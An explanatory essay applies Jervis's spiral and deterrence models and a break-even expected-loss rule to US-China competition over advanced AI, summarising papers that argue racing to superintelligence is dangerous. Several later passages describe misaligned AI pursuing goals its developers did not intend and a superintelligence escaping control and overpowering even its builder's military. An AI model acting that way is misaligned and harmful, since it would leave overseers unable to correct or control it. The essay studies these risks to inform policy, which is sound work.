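# The costs of misjudging China's intentions when misaligned AI threatens both sides

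## Jervis's two models of conflict and the two mistakes they warn against

Scholars of international relations have long studied how governments should treat rivals whose aims are uncertain. A rival that builds missiles may fear an attack or may be planning one, and the missiles look the same either way. Most of this work grew out of the two world wars and the Cold War. The problem has returned in US policy toward China, as the two countries compete to develop advanced artificial intelligence, which could escape its developers' control.

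Much of the vocabulary comes from Robert Jervis, an American political scientist at Columbia University. Jervis described two ways in which misjudging a rival can lead to war. A government can frighten a rival that only wanted safety, or embolden one that wanted conquest. Advice that prevents one kind of war tends to bring on the other, so a government needs to judge what its rival wants and, because that judgment may be wrong, which error would do more harm.

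Game theorists call a rival's basic goals its *type*. A *security seeker* wants to keep what it has and would accept mutual restraint if it trusted the other side. A *greedy state* wants to expand its power even when nobody threatens it. The term "greedy" comes from Charles Glaser, who preferred it to "expansionist" in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992) because a state can expand either because it wants more or because it is afraid. Glaser points out that even a state content with its borders may start a war if it thinks the war will make it safer. An invasion therefore does not settle which type a state is. *Needless hostility* is the mistake of treating a security seeker as greedy, and *misplaced trust* is the mistake of treating a greedy state as a security seeker.

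### The security dilemma

No world government enforces promises between states, so each state looks after its own safety, and most of the tools for doing so can also hurt someone else. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the standard definition of this problem: many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. (Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) traces the idea to John Herz in 1950 and Herbert Butterfield in 1951.) Bars on a house's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but a navy that keeps a country's shipping lanes open can also raid a neighbour's coast and cut off its trade.

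Jervis explains the incentives with Rousseau's stag hunt. Several hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can desert to catch a rabbit. Each hunter most wants everyone to stay and share the stag. His second choice is to catch a rabbit while the others wait in vain, his third is a general scramble for rabbits, and his last is to stay while someone else deserts. For states, the stag stands for mutual disarmament, the scramble for an arms race, and the hunter left with nothing for a disarmed state among armed ones. A hunter who doubts that the others will stay will desert, and one who merely suspects that the others doubt him has reason to desert first. This is a trust dilemma: both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to.

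Real governments have reasoned this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, while Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone built. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain, but that was still much better than letting Russia build alone. The memorandum's author therefore favoured building, without considering the case in which neither country built.

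Cooperation between states is also harder than in the stag hunt because leaders cannot bind their successors. Even a government that correctly judges its rival to be a security seeker today has to wonder about the rival's next leaders.

### The spiral model and the Anglo-German naval rivalry

The spiral model describes how two states that want only security can end up in conflict. The leaders of one state feel exposed and buy arms. They know they have no plan to attack and assume the leaders next door know it too. But the neighbours see a state acquiring the means to hurt them, cannot rule out that it intends to, and arm in turn. The first state's leaders do not think they threatened anyone, so they see no innocent reason for this buildup. They conclude that the neighbour is hostile and that their own first effort was too mild, and they buy more arms. After enough rounds, two states with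 minor differences can find themselves close to war.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on chapter 3 of Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, gives several reasons why leaders miss their own part in the spiral. Schoolbooks, for instance, present a country's past too favourably, so its leaders do not see that others might have reason to fear it. In the spiral model, threats drive the spiral, so it recommends conciliation.

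Leaders need not be foolish for this to happen. *Perception and Misperception* traces the danger to the threatened neighbour, which will arm and so undo the first state's gain. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* notes that this explains why a state ends up less safe than it was just after its own buildup, but not why it ends up less safe than before it started. The rival's inference about the state's motives can fill that gap. Drawing on the political scientist Andrew Kydd, the article notes that a spiral between security seekers needs only a rival who thinks the arming state *might* already feel safe. If it might, its new weapons are some evidence of greed, and a perfectly rational observer will become more suspicious. Another MIT OpenCourseWare handout separates spirals that misperception feeds from "tragic" ones that stem from security competition itself. Understanding the rival's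 outlook better may stop a spiral of misperception but will not remove a threat that is real.

The standard example is the rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, British officials saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, but no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was a weapon against Britain, but in any quarrel the British navy could seize German colonies and trade, which the Germans knew well and the British often overlooked.

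It is uncertain how well the case fits the model, and Jervis himself seems to have grown more doubtful. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, stated flatly that the permanent officials of the British Foreign Office overestimated German aggressiveness. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, recalled that the officials Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson had debated German intentions "brilliantly" at the time, and wrote that nobody can yet be sure whether the answer that guided British policy was right. He also suspected that Germany would have gone to war even if its leaders had known that they would face Britain, France and Russia together. He thought that even a Germany with no wish to dominate Europe would have been powerful, restless and paranoid enough to be a menace. None of this quite refutes the spiral model because, as Glaser observes, a critic has to show both that German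 leaders wanted a war and that insecurity was not the reason they wanted it.

### The deterrence model and the appeasement of Hitler

The deterrence model starts from a different rival, one that is greedy, feels safe, and understands that its opponent only wants to keep what it has. The opponent takes the rival's complaints at face value and makes a concession, hoping to settle the matter. The rival's leaders, who know the complaints were a pretext, conclude that threats work and ask for more. Eventually the opponent decides to stop conceding and says so, but it has already backed down from similar warnings, so the rival doesn't believe it. The rival pushes again, and this time the opponent goes to war.

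In the deterrence model, according to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, the defender wrongly expects concessions to improve the rival's behaviour, and the rival later wrongly expects the defender to back down again. The model's remedy is to refuse early and visibly. The handout also gives a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with reputation. Some concessions strengthen the rival, so it can take things it couldn't have taken before, and its aims grow with its means.

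Britain's treatment of Hitler in the 1930s shaped the deterrence model. British leaders applied the spiral model, believing that German hostility came largely from fear of encirclement. Jervis thinks they did so partly because of the lessons they had drawn from the First World War. But that model did not fit Hitler. In the summer of 1939, after several years of concessions, he doubted that Britain would fight at all. Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception* that by September Hitler did expect Britain and France to fight, but doubted that they would go on once Poland had fallen.

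Jervis argues that misplaced trust in Hitler left Britain and France to fight the Second World War on far worse terms, but did not cause it. Both Hitler and his opponents preferred war to the concessions that peace would have required of them. Had Britain and France understood him, they would have fought much earlier, with the military balance in their favour, and could have won fairly quickly. The harm from misplaced trust depends on how much the trusting side's position weakens before it recognises the other side's intentions.

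### Why the remedies collide

Conciliation calms a frightened rival, but threats alarm it. If the rival is greedy, conciliation encourages it and threats restrain it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, either approach would work in some cases and neither would in others. The hard cases are those where one approach succeeds and the other makes matters worse, and a government usually cannot tell in advance that it is in such a case or which approach is right.

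During the Cold War this produced long arguments between writers who urged reassurance and writers who urged strength. Jervis thought most of them had misunderstood their disagreement, which was over what the Soviet Union wanted, not over values or general theories of world politics. Some believed that it only wanted to keep what it had, but they offered little or no evidence for this.

An observer also can't tell which model fits a conflict just by watching its course. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened throughout the 1930s and up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis argues that this was not a spiral, although it looks like one from outside. In his account, Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, the United States preferred to fight rather than see Japan succeed, and their threats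 mostly brought that conflict into the open.

### Which mistake costs more

A government may have to act before it knows its rival's type, so it has to compare the two possible mistakes. Jervis comes closest to a rule for doing so in his 1968 article. He argues that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, but warns that correcting for this would not necessarily serve their interests, because they have to consider the value of the possible outcomes as well as the probabilities. Leaders may judge that the expected harm from an unnecessary cycle of arms and tension, meaning its probability multiplied by the damage it would do, is smaller than the expected harm from wrongly taking another state for a friend. Jervis does not estimate either quantity or claim that the leaders would be right.

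It is easy to underestimate the harm of treating a peaceful rival as hostile. Jervis quotes Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, on the views of Senator Henry Jackson, for whom he then worked. Jackson thought the United States should build up arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. If the Soviets were aggressive, it would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money. That is correct only if a peaceful rival never feels threatened. China's intervention in Korea in 1950 is a counterexample. As American troops advanced toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of Chinese intervention, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still could not see why their advance might have alarmed anyone, and they attributed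 the intervention to unremitting hostility.

The harm from the opposite mistake, trusting a rival who then cheats, varies a great deal from one state to another. Jervis argues in his 1978 article that fear of this harm drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that cooperation becomes more likely as the harm shrinks. A state that can survive a broken agreement or a surprise attack has what he calls a "margin of time and error", so it can wait to see what its rival does instead of guessing. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could safely watch disturbances on the Continent and deal with an aggressor once he had shown himself. Austria, with strong powers all around it, would have been in grave danger by then, so it tried to police the internal affairs of its neighbours.

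The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was also about the size of this margin. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US lead was large enough to keep the country safe even if the Soviet Union moved ahead for a time. Supporters thought that a Soviet bomb first would almost certainly mean catastrophe. A margin that comes from sheer superiority has a drawback, because an invulnerable state can also bully others, and they will arm against it. Jervis thinks a state is best placed when it would lose little if the other side cheated but a great deal, in the long run, if cooperation collapsed.

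Jervis also asked whether a government could avoid relying on a guess about which type of rival it faces. If it cannot remove its uncertainty, he wrote in *War and Misperception*, it should choose policies that "will not fail disastrously" when their assumptions turn out wrong. That means deterring without setting off a spiral, and conciliating without tempting an aggressor. As a practical test, the 1976 book says leaders should estimate how the rival will respond if its intentions differ from the ones they think most likely (p. 113, quoted in Domsalla's student notes, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*). Jervis admitted that the task is difficult and that neither officials nor academics had fully dealt with it.

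Assuming the worst about a rival is no substitute for judging its motives. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* disputes Jervis's remark that states tend to assume the worst when they cannot read a rival's motives. Ambiguous evidence alone gives a government no reason to change its estimate, and worst-case assumptions can justify policies more provocative than the real odds of hostility warrant.

### Rivals that are both greedy and afraid

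Neither model covers rivals that are both greedy and insecure, which want to expand for gain and also fear for their safety. Such rivals may be common, and Glaser's main correction concerns them. Glaser treats greed and insecurity as separate features, so a state can have either, both or neither. The deterrence model covers greedy states that are secure, and the spiral model covers insecure states that are not greedy.

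Threats can make a greedy state more dangerous if it is also insecure. Insecure states compromise less, take a harder line in crises, and have more reason to launch a preventive war before their position weakens. Pressure can also shift the balance of power among factions inside the rival state without changing any individual's mind. Yet concessions alone are risky too, because the state's greed is real. A defender has to deny it gains while frightening it as little as possible. In Glaser's account, this usually counts against offensive forces, though not always. He notes that this approach can lead to the same policies Jervis recommends for a government that does not know which model applies.

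Going by Jervis's description, Germany before 1914 plausibly belongs in this category. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout describes a similar one, "neurotic Wilhelmine states" that commit aggression and then forget having done so. The handout suggests that appeasement may be safer with such a state than with one that knows it is an aggressor. Scholars disagree about whether fear still matters once greed is present. The political scientist Randall Schweller holds that there is no security dilemma at all where a greedy state exists, but Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* disagrees. If Glaser is right, a government that learns its rival is greedy still does not know how hard to press it.

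### A danger that neither model included

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the worst case, people lose control of it. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is fast if it takes months or less.

In both of Jervis's models, the harm comes from the other state, which attacks, takes what it can get, or stumbles into a war. A misaligned superintelligence could threaten both rivals whichever of them built it. The nearest precedent is nuclear war. Jervis compared the superpowers' position to the game of chicken, in which any outcome, even surrender, is better than war, and he reasoned that war should not occur as long as both sides were minimally rational and kept control of their own behaviour. But nuclear war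 requires somebody to launch the missiles, whereas a government racing to build superintelligence could cause a catastrophe without any attack, even if its rival wanted only safety and even if it won the race. Needless hostility therefore carries a danger missing from the spiral model, because racing is dangerous even if it never leads to war. Misplaced trust also carries a new danger. A greedy rival that breaks an agreement on AI might gain a commanding lead, but it might also lose control of what it builds, and the state that trusted it would suffer either way.

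## A rule for comparing the two mistakes

Three numbers are enough to turn Jervis's verbal comparison of the two mistakes into a rule. Let p be the probability that the rival is greedy. H, the extra loss from needless hostility, is how much worse a government does by being firm with a security seeker than by showing restraint. T, the extra loss from misplaced trust, is how much worse it does by showing restraint toward a greedy state than by being firm. A *firm policy* on AI means racing to stay ahead and denying technology to the rival, whatever the rival does. A *restrained policy* means limiting one's own most dangerous AI development on condition that the rival does the same.

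Firmness is a mistake only if the rival is a security seeker, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected extra loss is (1 − p) × H. Restraint is a mistake only if the rival is greedy, so its expected extra loss is p × T. Restraint is therefore better when

p × T < (1 − p) × H.

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + T) < H, and dividing by H + T gives

p < H / (H + T).

The fraction on the right is the *break-even probability*. Below it restraint has the lower expected loss, and above it firmness does.

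Take H = 20 and T = 80 as a baseline. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either loss. The break-even probability is 20/(20 + 80), or 0.20. At p = 0.20, firmness has an expected extra loss of 0.8 × 20 = 16, and restraint has one of 0.2 × 80 = 16. Losses of 1 and 4 would give the same break-even probability, because the rule depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

H and T are differences between losses. Suppose that, facing a greedy China, the United States would lose 60 even if Washington responded as well as possible, and 140 if Washington wrongly held back. T is then 80, the extra loss from holding back. Somebody who used 140 for T would get a break-even probability of 0.125 and would be too quick to race.

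### Agreeing on the rival and disagreeing on policy

Three imaginary officials show how the numbers can divide people.

| Official | p | H | T | Expected extra loss if firm | Expected extra loss if restrained | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 20 | 80 | 14 | 24 | Firm |
| B | 0.30 | 60 | 80 | 42 | 24 | Restrained |
| C | 0.10 | 20 | 80 | 18 | 8 | Restrained |

A and B think China is equally likely to be greedy. B wants restraint because B expects a needless race to do three times as much damage as A expects, perhaps because it could end with people losing control of an AI system. A and C agree on what each mistake would cost, but they disagree on policy because C thinks China is less likely to be greedy. New intelligence about Chinese intentions might settle the argument between A and C, but it could leave the one between A and B unresolved.

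Jervis's 1978 article makes a similar distinction between two reasons why leaders in the same situation feel different amounts of danger. They may perceive the threat (p) differently, or they may be willing to give up different amounts for a little more security. Leaders who value security above everything else find being exploited intolerable, so their T is very high and even a minimal threat alarms them. Pressing needs at home have the opposite effect, because an arms race would take resources from those needs, which raises H.

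Public debate is mostly about p. Jervis wrote in *Psychology and Security* that the fundamental question in most foreign policy disputes is whether the hostility reflects a real conflict of interests or is at least partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. That is a good first question, but A and B could answer it the same way and still disagree about what to do.

The formula also gives the value of knowing a rival's type. A government that knew this for certain would avoid both mistakes, so the knowledge is worth the average loss it would otherwise face under the better policy. Under the baseline, that is 16 when p is 0.20, but only 1.6 when p is 0.02. Evidence about a rival's aims is most valuable to a government close to its break-even point.

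### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

The formula does not explain why a greedy state would exploit restraint or why a security seeker would return it. Game theorists represent the difference by how each type ranks four outcomes. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) uses the following payoffs, where a higher number is better for that state.

| Outcome | Security seeker | Greedy state |
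|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It races while the rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while the rival races | −1 | −1 |

The two columns differ only in the top two rows. A greedy state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 2 rather than 1 if the rival holds back, and 0 rather than −1 if the rival races. Two greedy states will therefore both race and get 0 each, though mutual restraint would have given each of them 1. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. A security seeker does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to race if it expects its rival to race, which is the trust dilemma of Rousseau's stag hunt. In Jervis's terms, the reasons to defect are only defensive in the stag hunt but also offensive in the prisoner's dilemma.

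A security seeker does not know which kind of rival it faces. If the rival is another security seeker, mutual restraint can last, since neither side gains by breaking it. If the rival is greedy, the only stable outcome is a race. With these payoffs, H = 2 − 1 = 1 and T = 0 − (−1) = 1, so the break-even probability is 0.50.

In the table, greedy states also prefer mutual restraint (1) to a race (0). A greedy China might therefore sign an agreement to limit AI because it sincerely preferred the agreement to a race, and still break it if it could do so unnoticed. The other side could learn little from China's willingness to sign about whether China was greedy, so much would depend on what violations it could detect.

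### Uncertainty about the other side

Kydd's theory of trust uses these two types and defines trust as the probability, 1 − p, that a state assigns to its rival being a security seeker. Under the baseline, a government should hold back only if its trust is at least 0.80. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) works out the earlier point that arming makes even a rational rival more suspicious. Each state in the model is unsure whether the other is greedy and how much the other fears *it*. Each side's p therefore depends partly on what the other has been building.

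The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky derive the break-even formula in different notation in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024). In their basic model, a normal state gets 1 if both sides hold back, 0 if both race, g (less than 1) if it races alone, and −l if it holds back alone. A "bad" state always races. A normal state should hold back only if the probability that its rival is bad is at most 1 / (1 + l/(1 − g)). This equals H / (H + T), since H here is 1 − g and T is l.

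In their model, both sides have to pass the test, a condition the formula leaves out. Suppose Beijing were certain that the United States was a security seeker, but Washington's p was 0.30 and its break-even probability 0.20. Washington would race, and Beijing, knowing this, would race too. Even when both sides trust each other enough, a race remains possible, as in any trust dilemma.

So a low p is necessary but not sufficient for restraint to make sense. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, makes a related point about current policy. If China and Russia are greedy, deterring them would mean strengthening American military advantages, communicating resolve and trying to weaken them, but if they are insecure "the solution is not so simple". Suppose Washington thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that China is greedy, but also thinks that a security-seeking China would race out of fear one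 time in five. The chance that China races is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28. That is above the baseline break-even point, so Washington should race even though it thinks China is very probably peaceful. The calculation assumes that holding back does as much harm against a frightened rival as against a greedy one. This may be too gloomy, because a frightened state has less wish to exploit a lead.

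It helps if one side can move first and the other can see clearly what it did. In the version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model where the states move in turn, the second state answers racing with racing, so the first can no longer hope to race alone. If it races against a security seeker, it now loses the whole difference between peace and a race, and H rises from 1 − g to 1. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, the break-even probability is 0.20 if both sides choose at once and 0.33 if one moves first and the other sees the move clearly. It falls to 0.26 if there is a 10 percent chance that the second state mistakes restraint for racing, and to 0.17 if the chance is 20 percent, which is worse than choosing at once.

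*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the states are unsure about the situation instead of each other's character. Each has only a slightly imprecise estimate of how much an attacker would gain by striking first, and if the gain is large enough, even a peaceful state will arm. A state whose estimate slightly favours the defender might be willing to hold back, but it thinks there is about an even chance that the rival's estimate is less favourable to the defender and that the rival will therefore arm. Under the baseline it needs to be 80 percent sure that the rival will hold back, so it arms too. The same reasoning then applies to a state whose estimate favours the defender slightly more, and so on until nobody holds back. This happens even when both states are certain that both prefer peace and each knows that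 the other is certain. Talking beforehand often does not help either.

Acharya and Ramsay offer the endless chain of guesses as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their rivals see them. Their result also assumes that the states can only talk. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that a state can reduce mistrust by doing something risky that a greedy state would not do, if trustworthy states will take more risk than untrustworthy ones to reach mutual cooperation.

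Suppose two states play twice with the payoffs in the table, with smaller stakes in the first round, and each thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that the other is a security seeker. In a single round both would race, since they would need a 50 percent chance to hold back. But if the first round is worth between half as much as the second and the same amount, security seekers will hold back in it and greedy states will not, so each state learns the other's type. If the first round were worth less than half, a greedy state would also hold back, in order to exploit its rival later. If it were worth more than the second, a security seeker would find holding back too risky. At 10 percent trust, some stakes still work, but the range is narrow, with the first round worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second.

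Yoder and Haynes tested this theory in a laboratory, with people playing the two types. Peaceful players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in the theory. Peaceful pairs still often ended up competing, and low initial trust did more damage than in Kydd's model. Officials with months to study a signal might read it better than laboratory subjects did, but the experiment is still a reason not to assume that a well-designed gesture will bring p down as far as the theory predicts.

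### Where the rule can mislead

Real rivals are hard to sort into the two columns of a payoff table. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) argues that Nikita Khrushchev had largely defensive reasons for wanting to move the West on Berlin, such as propping up East Germany and keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands, even though he put missiles in Cuba partly to press the West over Berlin, which looks greedy. Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which a state would give up expansion if it could feel safe, but nothing its rivals can reasonably do will make it feel safe. Conciliating such a state can be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. The rule should therefore define p as the probability that the rival would take advantage of restraint, for whatever reason. The arithmetic still works, but evidence that a rival is merely afraid no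 longer lowers p by itself.

A rival's type can also change, sometimes because of what the other side does, but the rule treats p as the same under both policies. In the earlier example, the United States loses 60 against a greedy China if Washington is firm and 140 if it is not. Against a security-seeking China, it loses 20 if Washington is firm and nothing otherwise. If p is 0.25, firmness has an expected loss of 30 and restraint one of 35, so firmness is better. Now suppose that racing would strengthen the hawks in Beijing and raise the probability of greed to 0.40. The expected loss from firmness becomes 36, while that from restraint stays at 35, so restraint is narrowly better. The loss of 60, which dropped out of the original formula, matters again because firmness now makes it more likely. The same correction can favour firmness if concessions would feed the rival's ambitions, as in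 the deterrence model. Applying it requires an estimate of p under each policy.

Governments seldom choose between racing at full speed and stopping. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that two types and two actions are a simplification, and point readers to a critique by the political scientist James Fearon. The rule still works fairly well if a government applies it to one measure at a time. Tighter security around AI laboratories might alarm a peaceful rival very little and deny a greedy one a great deal. If H is 5 and T is 45, that measure is worth taking whenever p is above 0.10. A measure that frightens the rival more and protects less, with H and T both at 40, is worth taking only when p is above 0.50. An official with p at 0.30 would adopt the first and reject the second. The rule is harder to apply when measures interact, since a rival may judge the whole package.

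All three inputs are guesses, and historical evidence does little to correct them. Jervis pointed out in 1988 that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even with all the records open. A leader who thought a rival was probably aggressive may have made a sound judgment even if the rival turns out to have been peaceful, just as a 90% forecast isn't wrong merely because the event didn't happen. But a government only needs to know whether p is above or below the break-even probability. If H could be anywhere from 10 to 40 and T anywhere from 40 to 120, the break-even probability lies between about 0.08 and 0.50. An official who puts p at 0.05 should favour restraint across that whole range, and one who puts it at 0.60 should favour firmness. Many people's estimates probably fall in between, and they would have to narrow down the losses before they could use the rule.

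The most serious objection to the rule is that it relies on expected cost even when a loss would be permanent. Averages are easiest to defend when a decision is repeated many times, and a government may get to make this one only once. Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists associated with John Mearsheimer, think states must protect themselves against any possibility of exploitation. As Yoder and Haynes describe this position, a state must act as if it were certain that others are hostile. In the rule, this makes T so large that the break-even probability is practically zero. Similarly, in Jervis's stag hunt, a hunter who will starve if he misses one meal will chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions.

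A government that ignored the odds and cared only about minimising its worst possible loss would race under the baseline even if p were one in a thousand, because 20 is less than 80. It would accept an expected extra loss of about 20 to avoid an expected loss of 0.08. The hunter's reasoning also requires that only one of the two mistakes can be fatal. If a needless race could end with people permanently losing control of AI, both policies have a worst case with no recovery, and planning for the worst favours neither.

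A government in that position can leave money and influence aside and compare how much each mistake adds to the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that racing against a security seeker would add 4 percentage points to that chance, and holding back against a greedy state would add 10. The break-even probability that the other state is greedy is then 4/14, or about 0.29. Someone who refuses to weigh human survival against ordinary gains can still use this version, since it counts only the risk of permanent disaster.

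## The case that needless hostility is the costlier mistake

Several philosophers and AI policy researchers think the United States has more to fear from starting a race to superintelligence than from trusting China too much. Their main argument is that a needless race could ruin even the country that won it, which would make H in the break-even rule very large. Some of them add that T is smaller than people assume. Most of them don't argue that China is benevolent.

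### Three ways to lose a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing exposes a country to three dangers. The country might lose, since at most one side can win. The race might also start a war, or people might lose control of the AI.

War could start in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear state that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each enter a confrontation believing it was the stronger. A state that thought its rival was about to pull ahead might be quicker to attack, even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a war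 to start.

Racing also makes a loss of control more likely. Developing advanced AI safely is slower and harder, so a state desperate to be first will be tempted to skimp on safety. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to shorten the time for alignment research (work on preventing misalignment), draw money and people away from it, and keep American and Chinese researchers from doing it together. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. The risk also grows with the number of projects. If two projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent.

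Some people who want to race also take this danger seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would want to use its lead this way. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. The point about Washington seems stronger, because a lead improves safety only if the government holding it is willing to give some of it up.

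### Why winning might not help

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant their opponents' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the racer.

China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before it was finished. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because China could keep pace if its spies could get into the project and would have more reason to use force if they couldn't.

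The same assumptions make losing control of AI both worse and more likely. A system that could overpower the world's armed forces could also overpower those of the country that built it. And a lead is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for other states to catch up, which also leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Even a controlled superintelligence could end American democracy. Whoever ran it would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the American military as over China. Katzke and Futerman think a race would make this more likely because the government would have to work fast and in secret.

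This argument against racing works only for people who accept its assumptions. Somebody who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, can reject it, but then has much less reason to race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead without joining such a race. But their shorter version of the argument in AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), lists American controls on chip exports among the signs that the country was moving toward a race. Those controls also help maintain a general lead, and Chinese officials would have trouble telling which purpose Washington had in mind.

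Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. H is then 10 − 2 = 8 and T is 1 − 0 = 1, so the break-even probability that the rival will race is 8/9, or about 0.89. A state with these payoffs should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. The exact figure means little, but in general, the worse a race would be for everyone, the less confident each side has to be that the other will hold back.

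### Less time for safety work

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) harms safety. It defines AGI as AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. Borrowing a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a developer is safe as long as its AI stays within the range of capabilities that the developer knows how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests that warn when a system is about to leave that range, but these warnings are of little use to a developer who feels unable to stop.

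Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the argument that faster progress helps alignment researchers by giving them more capable systems to study. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, each generation of AI lasts half as long, so researchers have half as much time to study it or use it for safety work. A racing government could compensate by spending more on safety, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to push most of the labour into making AI more capable. Some protections also can't be hurried, such as legislation or an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

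Those who think needless hostility is the worse mistake doubt that winning the AI race would bring as large an advantage as racers expect. AI might give a decisive advantage over a rival many steps behind, but not over one a step or two behind. A rival could stay close by stealing a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does), or it could sabotage the leader's data centres.

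The table shows how they revise a state's payoffs as they add these arguments. The last row applies the break-even rule.

| Outcome for a state | View of those who favour racing | Counting the risks of a race | Doubting a decisive lead | Adding cooperation and deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races while the rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
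| It holds back while the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break-even probability | None: always race | None: always race | 0 | 0.67 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely mainly on the order of these numbers, so the 0.67 is only an illustration. Even after they account for the risks of a race and doubts about its prize, they find that a state with any suspicion of its rival should still race. Restraint becomes attractive only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They justify the increase by the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, which the two governments would first have to achieve.

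The argument could have been simpler. The table lowers the payoff for the danger of losing control only when both sides race, but a state that races alone also runs that danger. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 3, H and T would both be 1 and the break-even probability would be 0.50, even if mutual restraint were still worth only 3.

### What follows if China catches up

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning tasks, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace where the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles might as well run, but two runners who start level should agree to call off the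 race.

They also consider the possibility that a lead in AI compounds, so that each addition to it is worth more than the last. In that case, they concede, it can be rational for a country that is well ahead to press on. But two countries that are nearly level gain little from their first efforts to pull ahead, because small leads are worth little and the other side can match them. They suggest a jointly owned US-Chinese laboratory at the frontier, so that both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time.

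*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Dung, 2026) also aims to show that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, but it reaches nearly the opposite view of parity. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain they are that anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad losing control would be compared with the benefit of a safe win. When the states are almost level, cutting a few corners may decide who wins, so both race unless they think losing control would be bad enough to outweigh the chance of winning. If they do, the game becomes a trust dilemma, and if they fear losing control even more, each pauses whatever the other does.

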